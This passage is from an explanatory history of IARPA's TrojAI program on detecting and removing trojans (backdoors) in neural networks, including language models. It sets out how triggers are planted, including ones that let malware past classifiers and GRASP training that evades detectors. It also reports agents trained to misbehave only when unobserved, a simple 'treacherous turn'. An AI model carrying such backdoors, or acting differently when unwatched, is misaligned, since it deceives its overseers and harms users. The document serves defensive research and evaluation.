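Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each class *t*, the method then looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

average loss(*f*(*x′*), *t*) + *λ* · sum(*m*).

The first term is small when the model *f* assigns the stamped images to class *t*. The second is small when the mask covers few pixels, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. The computer can calculate how a slight change to any pixel would affect the total, so it starts from a random mask and pattern and improves them in small steps.

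For a normal class, the mask usually has to cover a fair part of the image before the model assigns pictures of other things to that class. If the class is a trojan's target, a small patch should be enough. The method therefore runs the search once per class and checks whether one mask is unusually small.

Suppose a model has ten classes and the search ends with masks that cover these numbers of pixels:

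| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mask size** | 92 | 105 | 88 | 110 | 97 | 21 | 101 | 95 | 108 | 99 |
| **Distance from the median** | 6 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 1 | 77 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

The median mask size is 98, and the median of the distances in the last row is 6.5. *Neural Cleanse* multiplies the 6.5 by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, and gets 9.6. The mask for class 5 is 77 pixels smaller than the median, so its anomaly score is 77 divided by 9.6, or about 8. The method treats a small mask with a score above 2 as a sign of a trojan. Class 2, which has the next smallest mask, scores only about 1. The model therefore looks trojaned, with class 5 as the likely target, and the mask and pattern for class 5 approximate the trigger.

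TrojAI's models caused several problems for this method. The method searches for a patch that sends *every* image to class *t*, but many of TrojAI's triggers worked on only one class. Finding those requires a search for each pair of source and target classes, which for ten classes means 90 searches instead of ten, all within a tight time limit. A search for a small mask will also miss a photo filter, because a filter changes every pixel.

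Purdue's K-Arm method reduced the computation needed by not finishing every search. It works on one candidate at a time and gives more steps to candidates whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. The choice is partly random, so K-Arm also returns to candidates whose masks shrink slowly at first. In one TrojAI model, for example, the true target's mask was larger than many others until the fifth pass. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with *Neural Cleanse* and another older scanner, ABS, and slightly improved accuracy.

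SRI's TopoTrigger added assumptions about what a trigger looks like, favoring connected patches over scattered specks. It produces several different candidate triggers for each model, and a small neural network trained on labeled models then evaluates their shape, color and effect. Its accuracy rose by about 10 percent for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. This form of trigger inversion therefore depended partly on having many labeled examples, as weight analysis does.

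To find filter triggers, Purdue's UNICORN learns a transformation of the image, for example into the frequencies that make up its textures, and searches for the trigger in the transformed image as well as in individual pixels.

An attacker can also make a trojan harder to search for. TrojAI performers found that the output of trojaned models tends to change gradually as a trigger-carrying input is altered, which helps a step-by-step search find the trigger. They then designed GRASP, a way of training the trojan that removes this advantage, and bypassed detectors that rely on such a search. The 2019 call had excluded inventing new attacks, but GRASP exposed a weakness that the contest's scores would not have shown.

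### PICCOLO and the problem of words

Gradual improvement works for images because a pixel can become slightly redder. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because a language model first converts each word or word fragment into an entry number in a fixed dictionary, and there is no entry between 400 and 401 for a search to try.

PICCOLO, another Purdue method, avoids this problem by replacing the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary were only "film", "great", "mercury" and "the", each word might start at 25 percent. PICCOLO also rewrites the model's first stage as ordinary multiplication, so that the model can accept this list as input. When one word has a probability of 100 percent, the rewritten model behaves exactly like the original.

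The search now works much as it does for images. PICCOLO inserts the unknown word into sample sentences and adjusts the probabilities to make the model misclassify them. The search might end with 85 percent on "mercury" and 5 percent on each of the other words, which makes "mercury" a suspected trigger.

PICCOLO runs a second test rather than trying to recover the exact trigger, because the phrase may have any number of words and a few likely words may not activate the trojan on their own. The test examines how the model internally represents the presence of a suspected word and how heavily the final classification relies on that representation. Some reliance on single words is normal, since a model that rates film reviews should react to "terrible", so PICCOLO treats only an especially strong reliance as the sign of a trojan.

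The Purdue researchers tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, 1,932 of them trojaned, from three TrojAI rounds and two more advanced attacks. Its ROC-AUC was around 0.9 for each round and attack. Reese and colleagues report that the method placed first in Rounds 6 and 7.

A search over mixtures may settle on a little of every word, which corresponds to no real input. Purdue's later method, DBS, controls this with a temperature setting that determines how strongly the mixture favors the highest-scoring word. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives the higher-scoring word 73 percent of the mixture, and a temperature of 0.1 gives it more than 99.9 percent. Starting at a low temperature tends to trap the search on the wrong word, so DBS starts higher and lowers the temperature as it goes. On 1,584 models from Rounds 6 to 8 and 120 from other attacks, DBS was more accurate than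 the four methods the researchers compared it with, by as much as 43 percent.

### Scores in the first eleven rounds

NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports results on the 100 holdout models for the four teams that had reached the target on the test models. IceTorch, a team whose institution and method NIST doesn't give, did best, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.22 and a ROC-AUC of 0.97. Perspecta followed with 0.28 and 0.92. The other two teams, with losses of 0.40 and 0.41, missed the target this time. The 95 percent confidence intervals on the losses were about 0.1, larger than the gap between the first two teams, so their ranking is uncertain.

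The next table lists the trigger-inversion results that Reese and colleagues report for Rounds 1 to 11. Each cell gives ROC-AUC, with cross-entropy in brackets. The months come from the dataset names, though Round 3 opened in October 2020.

| Round | Task | Training models | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, June 2020 | Image classification | 1,000 | 0.91 (0.30) | – | – |
| 2, August 2020 | Image classification | 1,104 | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.71 (6.19) | 0.88 (0.47) |
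| 3, December 2020 | Image classification | 1,008 | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.65 (1.54) | 0.91 (0.37) |
| 4, February 2021 | Image classification | 1,007 | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.61 (1.35) | 0.93 (0.34) |
| 5, March 2021 | Sentiment of a text | 1,656 | 0.94 (0.33) | 0.95 (0.31) | – |
| 6, April 2021 | Sentiment of a text | 48 | 0.94 (0.26) | 0.79 (0.79) | – |
| 7, May 2021 | Finding names in a text | 192 | 0.92 (0.30) | 0.83 (0.51) | – |
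| 8, September 2021 | Answering questions | 120 | 0.92 (0.31) | 0.84 (0.60) | – |
| 9, January 2022 | Mix of the text tasks | 210 | 0.92 (0.33) | 0.75 (0.59) | 0.85 (0.48) |
| 10, August 2022 | Locating objects in images | 144 | 0.96 (0.17) | – | – |
| 11, September 2022 | Image classification | 288 | – | – | 0.86 (0.48) |

Purdue reached the target in all ten rounds for which it has a score. Its ROC-AUC stayed close to 0.92 for two years, although the evaluators were trying to make each round harder and had reduced the number of training models. A method that reconstructs a trigger can work with few labeled models because it gets most of its information from the suspect model itself. That probably helped Purdue in the text rounds.

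Speed was a severe challenge in round 10 because an object detector reports many labeled boxes in each picture, and a trigger can affect any of them. The Purdue group estimates that scanners such as ABS and *Neural Cleanse* needed an average of 50 hours per model, while the limit was 10 minutes. Its own method, ODSCAN, needed a few hundred seconds. ODSCAN first tries to change the label of every box at once, then soon narrows the search to the boxes that respond most.

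Comparable scores for weight analysis start with Round 9, where an SRI detector that used histograms of the weights scored 0.77, well behind Purdue's 0.92. In Round 10, linear weight analysis tied with Purdue at 0.96 but had worse cross-entropy. In Round 11, linear weight analysis scored 0.99, while the next best entry scored 0.96 and SRI's trigger inversion only 0.86.

A change in how the evaluators built the models may explain the shift. Round 10 was among the first rounds to start from published, pretrained models, and Reese and colleagues write that this made detection "significantly easier" for weight analysis. If so, the high scores in 2022 are due as much to the test as to the method. The scores are still relevant to buyers, because retraining a published model is common, but they are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a model of unknown origin.

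Trigger inversion therefore has the stronger record in the text rounds, and weight analysis won the last image classification round of 2022. The evidence from the early image rounds is less clear. Purdue and SRI did well in them with trigger inversion, but IceTorch had the highest score in Round 1 and could have used either method or something else.

### Why false alarms persisted

Trigger inversion returns the smallest mask it can find for every class, even in a clean model, so the detector must then test whether that mask is suspiciously small. In the ten-class example, suppose the model is clean and the mask for class 5 covers 70 pixels instead of 21. The anomaly score is then 2.9, still above the threshold of 2, so *Neural Cleanse* raises a false alarm.

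A clean model can have an unusually small mask for two reasons. It may be bad at telling certain classes apart, so a small patch is enough to make it classify one sign as another. Or the search may have found an adversarial example.

This problem helped end Round 2 early. In October 2020, Kulp-McDowall, who advised IARPA on the program, wrote that the contest would move directly to Round 3, partly because of "concerns over false positives in the Round 2 data". Round 3 used the same kinds of models, but the evaluators added adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples and teaches the model to classify them correctly. A patch that still changes a model's answer after this training is more likely to be a real trigger. The evaluators also released only models with high accuracy, to reduce ordinary mistakes.

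SRI's ROC-AUC rose from 0.88 in Round 2 to 0.91 in Round 3, and Purdue's from 0.91 to 0.92. These small gains can't be attributed entirely to adversarial training, because the teams also had more time to improve their detectors.

Purdue worked on the same problem from the detector's side with Ex-Ray, which checks a trigger after another scanner has found it. Suppose the suspected trigger is a patch that makes a model read a 30 speed limit sign as an 80. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest group of neurons that accounts for how the model normally tells the two signs apart. Swapping those neurons' signals between pictures of the two signs also swaps the model's answers. Ex-Ray then finds the equivalent group for pictures of the 30 sign with and without the patch. If the two groups largely overlap, the patch probably just makes a 3 look like an 8, and Ex-Ray dismisses it. If they differ, the patch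 changes the model's answer in some other way and remains suspicious. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of *Neural Cleanse* by 25 percent, of ABS by 17 to 41 percent, and of an SRI scanner by 2 to 15 percent.

These efforts did not end the false alarms. Adversarial training makes a model more resistant to misleading patches, but some still work, and even an accurate classifier confuses some classes more than others. According to Reese and colleagues, the performers had to keep building filters for false positives, many of which were simple misclassifications. Buyers may find detection harder than the contest's scores suggest, because a vendor may not have used adversarial training, and a clean model trained without it is more likely to look trojaned.

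## 2022–2024: language models, new domains and attempts to remove trojans

IARPA first planned TrojAI as a two-year effort, then extended it in 2022. The second phase tested detectors on more kinds of models and added mitigation, which means removing or neutralizing a trojan so that the owner can keep using the model. Kristopher Reese, who was managing the program by February 2024, said in IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) that models in all the domains tried so far could be trojaned "with relative ease". Detection was harder, he said, especially in larger models.

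IARPA wanted to learn how well detection methods carry over from one domain to another. The table lists the detection rounds from December 2022 onward for which Reese and colleagues report scores. Some scores are one team's result and others are averages over several detectors, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Round | Task of the models | Training models | Test models | Reported ROC-AUC |
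|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Spotting malicious PDF files | 120 | 120 | 0.99 (best entry) |
| February 2023 | Locating objects in images | 121 | 185 | 0.93 (Purdue) |
| July 2023 | Crossing a grid with lava | 238 | 238 | 1.00 (SRI) |
| August 2023 | Crossing a grid with random lava | 222 | 296 | 1.00 (SRI) |
| August 2023 | Answering questions | 120 | 240 | 0.99 (Purdue and Rutgers) |
| November 2023 | Spotting malicious Android apps | 120 | 120 | 0.99 (SRI) |
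| February 2024 | Spotting malicious network traffic | 48 | 48 | 0.71 (SRI) |
| March 2024 | The same, with addresses scrambled | 384 | 48 | 0.81 (average of three detectors) |
| April 2024 | Language model | 12 | 12 | 1.00 (four teams) |
| August 2024 | Analyzing Windows malware | 120 | 462 | 0.72 (average of five detectors) |
| September 2024 | Finding a remembered object | 48 | 48 | 0.98 (Purdue and Rutgers) |
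| October 2024 | Driving a simulated robot | 80 | 80 | 0.999 (Peraton and Indiana) |
| October 2024 | Language model that follows instructions | 11 | 136 | below 0.6 |

### Object detectors and malware classifiers

Besides causing a wrong label, a trigger for an object detector can delete one of the boxes the model draws, add a false one or move an existing one. In one of the evaluators' examples, a patch on a single zebra makes the model miss that animal but still find the rest of the herd. The evaluators also gave some patches a texture to make them harder to reconstruct.

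In the cybersecurity rounds, attacks were usually meant to get malware past a filter. In the PDF round, for example, each model was a small network that received 135 numbers describing a file, such as its page count and the number of scripts in it. The evaluators worked out which of these numbers most influenced a clean model, then chose between 3 and 30 of them and fixed a value for each to form the trigger. They added the trigger to some of the harmless training files and kept the label "harmless", so checking the labels would not have revealed a mistake. The model learned to treat this combination of values as a sign of a safe file. The evaluators also used software to check that each altered list of numbers still corresponded to a PDF that someone could make.

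They applied the same idea to Android apps and network traffic. For the Android models, the trigger could involve only an app's declared hardware and permissions. For the traffic models, they turned the first 784 bytes of a session into a 28-by-28 grayscale image and restricted the trigger to bytes that an attacker could change without breaking the connection. The models in the Windows round instead identified which packing tool had compressed a piece of malware, and the trigger was an extra section of arbitrary bytes in the file.

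Detectors did very well on the PDF and Android models and much worse on the network and Windows models. The harder rounds used models that read raw bytes instead of a prepared list of features, which may have made the trojans harder to detect. But the rounds also differed in network design, number of models and type of trigger, so the scores aren't enough to identify the cause.

### Agents and the "treacherous turn"

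Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding it for the results of its actions. In the July 2023 round, the agent had to cross a grid divided by a line of lava, with one safe square as a bridge. It received the 7-by-7 block of squares ahead of it as a set of numbers. The evaluators made the trigger by multiplying those numbers by one constant and adding another. During training, they rewarded the agent for reaching the goal when the trigger was absent and for entering the lava when it was present.

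An attacker could rarely alter the signal between an agent's sensors and its network, so the evaluators next used a trigger that could occur in the agent's surroundings, a cross made of five lava squares. SRI's trigger-inversion methods scored 1.00 in both rounds. The evaluators then built a maze in which the agent had to remember an object it had seen, with a pattern of wall colors as the trigger. In a fourth round, a simulated wheeled robot would chase an obstacle instead of avoiding it if other moving objects flanked or followed it. Detection scores remained high in these two rounds.

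The evaluators also studied something closer to deliberate deception, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn": an AI system conceals an unwanted aim while people can still stop it, then acts on that aim once they can't. They tried to produce a simple version by training agents in environments with a signal representing an observer and rewards that favored misbehaving when unobserved. According to Reese and colleagues, no treacherous turn arose naturally from this training, but the team could easily plant similar behavior by poisoning the training data or training an agent to imitate examples of it.

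This is weak evidence about whether such behavior could arise in more capable systems, because the agents were small and their environments simple. It shows only that a network can learn the behavior when someone trains it to. None of the four reinforcement-learning contests included this behavior, so the high scores above don't show that the detectors would have found it.

### Perfect scores on language models

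TrojAI could start work on large language models after February 2023, when Meta released its LLaMA models, which were among the first that researchers could download. The April 2024 round had only 12 training models and 12 test models. Four teams reached a ROC-AUC of 1.00.

This was easier because the evaluators had planted each trojan by training the model to respond to an exact phrase with an exact reply. The repetition left a trace that could be detected without the full trigger. For example, a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" always completed "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer", which was suspicious because ordinary text continues "mercury" in many other ways.

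Purdue's detector, BAIT, used this effect to search for the planted reply instead of the trigger. Suppose the planted reply is "Michael! He is the best!", which the Purdue researchers used in their own tests. BAIT gives the model a set of ordinary prompts, with "Michael" added as the first word of each answer. It then measures the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, averaged over the prompts. A clean model's predictions should vary with the prompt. A trojaned model may assign a high probability to "He is the best" after almost any prompt, even without the trigger. BAIT repeats this with every entry in the model's vocabulary as the first word, and flags the model if it finds a reply whose score exceeds 0.9. This requires only tens of thousands of starting points, far fewer than a search through all possible triggers.

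The Purdue researchers also tested BAIT beyond the 12 contest models, on a collection of 125 that included three they had trojaned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service without access to the weights. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger and reply together. However, all the trojans in this collection had fixed replies.

The perfect contest scores are unlikely to be luck. If half of the 12 test models contained trojans, a detector guessing at random would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking them all correctly. But 12 similarly built models can't represent the variety a buyer might encounter. The evaluators left this round out of their analysis of what made detection difficult because 12 models were too few to compare training settings.

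### What happened with weaker trojans

The April 2024 round included a trojaned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. An attacker may not need a trigger that reliable. If a trigger works 30 percent of the time and the attacker can make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. A less reliable trojan may also need fewer poisoned examples.

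Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute therefore tested the leading detectors on models rejected from the contest. They selected 12 language models that performed well enough on ordinary questions but in which every trigger had an attack success rate below 95 percent. The four detectors with perfect contest scores varied widely on these models, and the worst did roughly as well as random guessing.

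The same researchers had seen a much smaller effect in the August 2023 question-answering round. The evaluators had measured a trojan's success with an F1 score, which here measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the model's answers match the attacker's chosen answers. Official trojaned models needed a score above 0.75. Most of the weaker trojaned models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. Yet when the researchers ran every team's submissions on the weaker models, the median loss in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

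A weak trojan is therefore not always harder to find. The difference may arise because the best language-model detectors depended on a nearly certain reply. BAIT, for example, looks for a reply in which each word makes the next highly probable, and incomplete training could weaken that chain. The question-answering teams also had 120 example models to learn from, compared with 12 for the language-model teams. The language-model result shows that a perfect score can be fragile, but it comes from too few models to give a reliable estimate of the usual loss.

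### The October 2024 language-model round

The evaluators responded to the easy completions by making the triggered reply vary, though the trigger was still an exact word or phrase. They used an open Llama model to write altered answers to a large set of questions and trained the contest models on both the ordinary and the altered answers. In one example, a trojaned model answers the user's question correctly and then advertises a fictional product related to it. The models also generated advertisements that weren't in their training data.

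In the October 2024 detection round, the submitted detectors had ROC-AUC scores below 0.6 on 136 test models, little better than chance. Their cross-entropy loss was above 1.0, worse than guessing the same probability for every model. The evaluators considered the detectors too unreliable to justify further analysis of what they responded to.

The new design probably explains much of the drop, because a search for one fixed reply finds little when the advertisement changes with the question. The results also help explain why Reese and colleagues call language models a "security crisis" in their summary despite the perfect scores six months earlier. Those scores showed that detectors could find memorized phrases, a much narrower ability than finding any behavior that someone might plant.

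### Why a leaderboard score can mislead

A detector can score well in one round because it has learned what that round's models have in common. NIST checked for this by running detectors from the second, third and fourth image rounds on models from all three. The ARM and UC San Diego team's Round 3 entries did well on Round 3 models but poorly on the others. The Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers team improved over time, and some of its Round 4 entries also did well on Round 2 models and reasonably well on Round 3 models.

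NIST also looked for overfitting, which happens when a detector fits its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. Several early Round 4 entries from the Perspecta team scored very well on the public training models but poorly on both hidden sets, test and holdout. Later entries did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones. The detectors NIST examined did not do much better on the test models than on the holdout models, so teams had apparently not been able to tune their software to the test set through repeated submissions. This makes the scores more trustworthy as a measure of performance within a round, but not across rounds.

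Average scores could also hide specific weaknesses. In the January 2022 text round, the better detectors correctly judged 86 percent of models without one kind of phrase trigger, but only 32 percent of models with it. In the August 2023 question-answering round, accuracy was 74 percent for models based on a compact network called TinyRoBERTa and 88 percent for the others.

Across the rounds, the choice of training data or of well-known network design often made little difference to detection. Training settings mattered more, including the number of passes through the training data and the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. A buyer may not know these settings, and so may be unable to tell whether the detector will work well on a suspect model.

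Detectors also have their own settings, which can affect their accuracy. Researchers retrained an ICSI detector 128 times with different learning rates and ran each version on 119 models. About 10 percent of the 15,232 results were wrong. When they instead varied the minimum number of examples in a branch of the detector's decision trees, 1 percent were wrong. Adapting a detector to a new kind of model usually requires retraining, so its success there may depend partly on the choice of settings.

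Combining several detectors could reduce the risk of missing a particular kind of trojan. Johns Hopkins researchers took each team's best detector and trained a set of decision trees to turn their scores into a single estimate. The combination had a lower cross-entropy loss than the best individual detector in every round from 0 to 10 except Round 2. In Round 5, the loss fell from 0.25 to 0.13. But the researchers trained and checked the combination on different portions of the same test set. Reese and colleagues report that combining detectors had varied results on the holdout models. They also found that detectors from different teams worked better together than detectors from one team, presumably because they made different mistakes.

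### The case for treating every model as suspect

Detection also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues, proved that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no test can find in a feasible amount of time. The proofs rely on assumptions from cryptography and related fields about which problems are too hard to solve in that time.

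One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a check to a model that changes its answer only when the input contains a valid signature, which the attacker can hide in small details of the input. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input that makes the model misbehave. The construction works for any model if secure signature schemes exist. It doesn't protect the attacker from a tester who looks inside the model, as TrojAI's detectors could.

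Another construction withstands inspection of the entire network and its training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which part of the model consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker secretly draws those numbers from a rigged distribution. Telling them apart from properly drawn numbers would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which the authors assume no efficient algorithm can solve. They prove a similar result for a simple neural network with random weights, under a different assumption.

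TrojAI's models were mostly of other kinds, so the theorems don't imply that their trojans were undetectable. If their assumptions hold, though, the theorems do mean that no efficient detector can work for every model. Goldwasser and colleagues also considered defenses that don't require detection, such as averaging a model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input. Under certain conditions on the data and the task, this prevents small changes to the input from activating a backdoor. Retraining alone may not be enough, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can build a network that ordinary further training leaves unchanged.

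Reese and colleagues cite this work as evidence that mitigation could be practical and could avoid some of the difficulty of perfect detection. They say the program also shifted toward mitigation because large models are expensive and an organization may not want to discard one that a detector has flagged. TrojAI opened its mitigation contests for image classifiers in June 2024 and for language models in October 2024.

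### Three ways to neutralize a trojan

A defender can leave the model unchanged and reject suspicious inputs. Peraton's methods first record how slight changes to a set of clean examples affect the model's outputs. The software then changes each new input in the same way and rejects it if the output shifts unusually compared with that record. This protects the user only if the software detects the trigger, and each false alarm blocks a legitimate input.

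Researchers at Boston University tried to remove triggers from images instead of rejecting the images. They blurred each image before passing it to the classifier, because many triggers have sharp edges or fine detail. They also tried splitting an image into coarse and fine patterns and removing the fine ones. The defender doesn't have to know what the trigger looks like, but blurring may also remove detail that is necessary for correct classification. A trigger that tints the whole image may survive blurring.

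Correcting the model means changing its weights. Selective Amnesia, or SEAM, a method from Peraton and Indiana University, does this in two steps. To clean a traffic sign classifier, for example, a defender first retrains it on clean pictures with random labels until it can no longer recognize signs or respond to the trigger. The defender then retrains it on a small set of clean pictures with correct labels. These teach it to recognize signs again but not to respond to the trigger, because none of them contains it.

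ETF-FT, developed at the University of California, San Diego, relies on a regularity called neural collapse. When a large classifier trains for long enough, the internal directions that represent its classes tend to spread out evenly. With three classes, they would lie 120 degrees apart. The researchers found that trojans disturb this symmetry. ETF-FT replaces the final layer with a random, perfectly symmetrical one, freezes it, and retrains the other layers on a small amount of clean data.

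### Measuring success with Fidelity

A defender could remove any trojan by making the model useless, so the mitigation contests had to measure both what the defender removed and what was left. The evaluators combined the two in a score called Fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

Fidelity is the share of the trojan's effect that the method removed, multiplied by the share of ordinary accuracy that the model kept. Suppose mitigation lowers a model's attack success rate from 95 to 19 percent and its accuracy from 90 to 81 percent. The first share is 76/95, or 0.80, and the second is 81/90, or 0.90, so fidelity is 0.72.

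A method that removed the trojan completely but kept only 72 percent of the accuracy would get the same score, although a hospital and a photo-sorting service might prefer different methods. For models that had no trojan, the evaluators set the first factor to 1, so the score measured only lost accuracy. For language models, they replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

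In the image contest, pruning (deleting selected weights) had a Fidelity score of 0.52. It reduced accuracy on clean models to 51 percent, so using it as a precaution can damage a model that has no trojan. SRI did much better with a separate network that compares a model's internal signals on a new input with its signals on 300 clean reference images. Fidelity was 0.79 when this network rejected suspicious inputs. When it corrected the signals instead, Fidelity was 0.94 according to the final report's text, but 0.97 in its results table.

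SRI had trained this network on 288 traffic sign classifiers, half of them trojaned. Most buyers would not have such a collection. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the reference images with pictures from a different domain, and the attack success rate after correction rose from 18 to 29 percent. Reese and colleagues call SEAM and ETF-FT promising and write that both seemed to do well on Fidelity, but their mitigation chapter gives no contest scores for either.

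Language models were much harder to repair. The best entry on the leaderboard in December 2024 had a Fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 66 percent of the time on average after its repairs. Even a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. The leaderboard's averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models were trojaned and 9 were clean, and such a program would get 0 on each trojaned model and 1 on each clean one.

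The entry that suppressed the trojans most reduced the average attack success rate to about 41 percent. But it also reduced the average MMLU score to 25 percent, the score expected from random guessing on a test with four answer choices, and its Fidelity was only 0.30.

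## 2023–2025: what TrojAI's evaluators found inside the models

Most TrojAI detectors gave a probability without explaining it, and most repairs changed a model without showing how its trojan worked. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute wanted to know what happens inside a model when a trigger appears, hoping this would help people build better detectors and repairs. The Johns Hopkins team worked on a related problem, which was that detectors kept mistaking clean models for trojaned ones.

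### Reading a trojan with a linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and passes a long list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates one property from such a list. The institute's researchers tested whether a probe could detect partway through the computation that a trojan was about to act. Unlike the contest's detectors, which classified whole models, a probe checks a single input to one model.

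The researchers used models that NIST had trained for the April 2024 language-model round, where every trigger and planted reply was a fixed phrase. NIST had trained 209 of them, including many that were never used in the contest. Because time and computing power were short, the researchers took only the first 40 by ID number. They built a separate set of probes for each trojan.

They split a public collection of questions and answers in half. In one half, they inserted the trigger at a random place in each text and deleted everything after it. They cut off the texts in the other half at random points. In a second version, they ended the clean texts with the last word of the trigger, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that word. They then ran all the texts through the model and saved its internal state at the final token after every layer. They counted the trojan as active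 if the text contained the trigger and the model produced the planted reply within the next 50 tokens.

The probe itself takes one subtraction. If *h* stands for an internal state, the probe is the direction

*d* = average *h* when the trojan is active − average *h* when it is not,

and the score of a new state is *d* · *h*, the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose each state had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 1) for active cases and (1, 3) for inactive ones. Then *d* is (4, −2). A new state of (4, 2) scores 12, which is close to the 18 that the active average scores. A state of (1, 2) scores 0, close to the inactive average's −2.

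Reese and colleagues report the ROC-AUC of the best layer for each trojan, with a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Choosing the best layer after seeing the test scores inflates these scores, but probably only a little, because performance leveled off around the fourth of 32 layers. When the clean texts ended with the trigger's last word, probes on the model's input did no better than guessing, but performance improved quickly over the next few layers. The model had apparently combined the trigger's words into one signal by then, and later layers preserved it.

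How the evaluators planted the trojan made the largest difference. The mean best score was 0.998 when the planted reply had always followed the trigger immediately during training, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. One possible reason is that the probe may be detecting the reply's first word, which a model must already represent when it is about to give the reply. The labels may also have contributed to the difference, since a reply that started after 60 tokens counted as inactive even though the trojan had worked.

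Trojans with a higher attack success rate seemed easier to detect, with a correlation of about 0.8 between success rate and probe score. Most of that correlation came from the difference between the two ways of planting trojans. The correlation was 0.48 among trojans with an immediate reply and −0.20 among the others.

These probes would not help an inspector find an unknown trojan, because training a probe takes labeled examples of the trigger, and an inspector who had those would already know the model was trojaned. The researchers also tested each probe only on the trojan it was trained to detect. A probe could still be useful for flagging a known trigger, and the results show that these trojans left a simple, detectable trace in the model's internal state.

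An inspector might instead guess the planted behavior and build a probe for it. Research on Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, suggests that this can fail. Gaperon's developers trained the models with harmless triggers that make them switch from English to another language. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an earlier analysis of the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. The trigger's signal passed through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes did not detect, and only the last layer turned it into a preference for French words. So a probe for French could have missed the trojan for much of the computation, even though French was the correct guess.

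### Searching for a trojan feature without labels

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labeled examples. It deals with the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to interpret. The autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state *x* as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the state from the few that are active:

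*x* ≈ *b* + *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *h*₁ is the strength of the first feature, *d*₁ is the direction it adds to the state, and *b* is a constant. Because training favors rebuilding the state accurately with few active features, each feature often comes to represent one recognizable idea. If a feature represented a trigger, an inspector might notice by looking at which words activate that feature.

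The Software Engineering Institute examined two models from the August 2023 question-answering round. One was clean, and the other answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. The researchers trained autoencoders with 16,384 features for each of the network's 12 layers. Several features of the clean model were easy to interpret, including one for quantities, one for the past, and one for music and other media.

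They expected the trigger to change the active features more in the trojaned model than in the clean one. To test this, they collected Wikipedia passages containing "playfully", passages containing "talkative" (a control word about as common), and a random sample of other passages. Passages with "playfully" may also differ in subject, which alone could activate different features, so the researchers compared only the features active on neutral words, such as a year, a sport or the name of a US city.

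They measured the overlap between two sets of features by dividing the number found in both sets by the number found in either. For example, a year might activate features 3, 8, 20 and 41 in ordinary passages and 3, 8, 20 and 57 in passages with the trigger. The sets share three of five features, so the overlap is 0.6. A trojan feature should reduce this overlap in the trojaned model when the trigger is present, and "talkative" should not.

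At several layers the overlap was lower in the trojaned model. But it was also lower when the researchers compared two sets of harmless passages, so they couldn't attribute the difference to the trigger. They concluded that they had no evidence of a trojan feature, but that this didn't prove autoencoders can't learn one. The comparison used only one model of each kind, so any difference might have been unrelated to the trojan. The test could also have missed a real trojan feature, because a feature that responds to "playfully" may be inactive on "2024" a few lines later. The researchers suggested using knowledge of the trojan to guide the autoencoder's training.

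Antoun and colleagues later took a similar approach with Gaperon models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and did find trojan features. One trigger was the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", which makes the models continue an English text in French. They compared the features active on the phrase's last token with those active on ordinary text and on plain requests for a translation. They scored each feature by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed triggers and false detections. In a middle layer of the larger model, the best feature for the French trigger scored 0.95 when about 0.02 percent of the autoencoder's training data contained triggers. In a later layer, increasing that share to 1 percent raised the best score from 0.30 to 0.87.

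Deleting a feature that reveals a trojan may not disable the trojan. In the larger model, one feature perfectly separated triggered prompts from the others, yet deleting it did not stop the switch to French. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, were much more useful for removing the behavior. In the best case, deleting a selected group of them reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82 to 3 percent. This may be relevant to the weak repairs in TrojAI's language-model contest, since a defender who edits the part that responds most clearly to the trigger may leave the trojan working.

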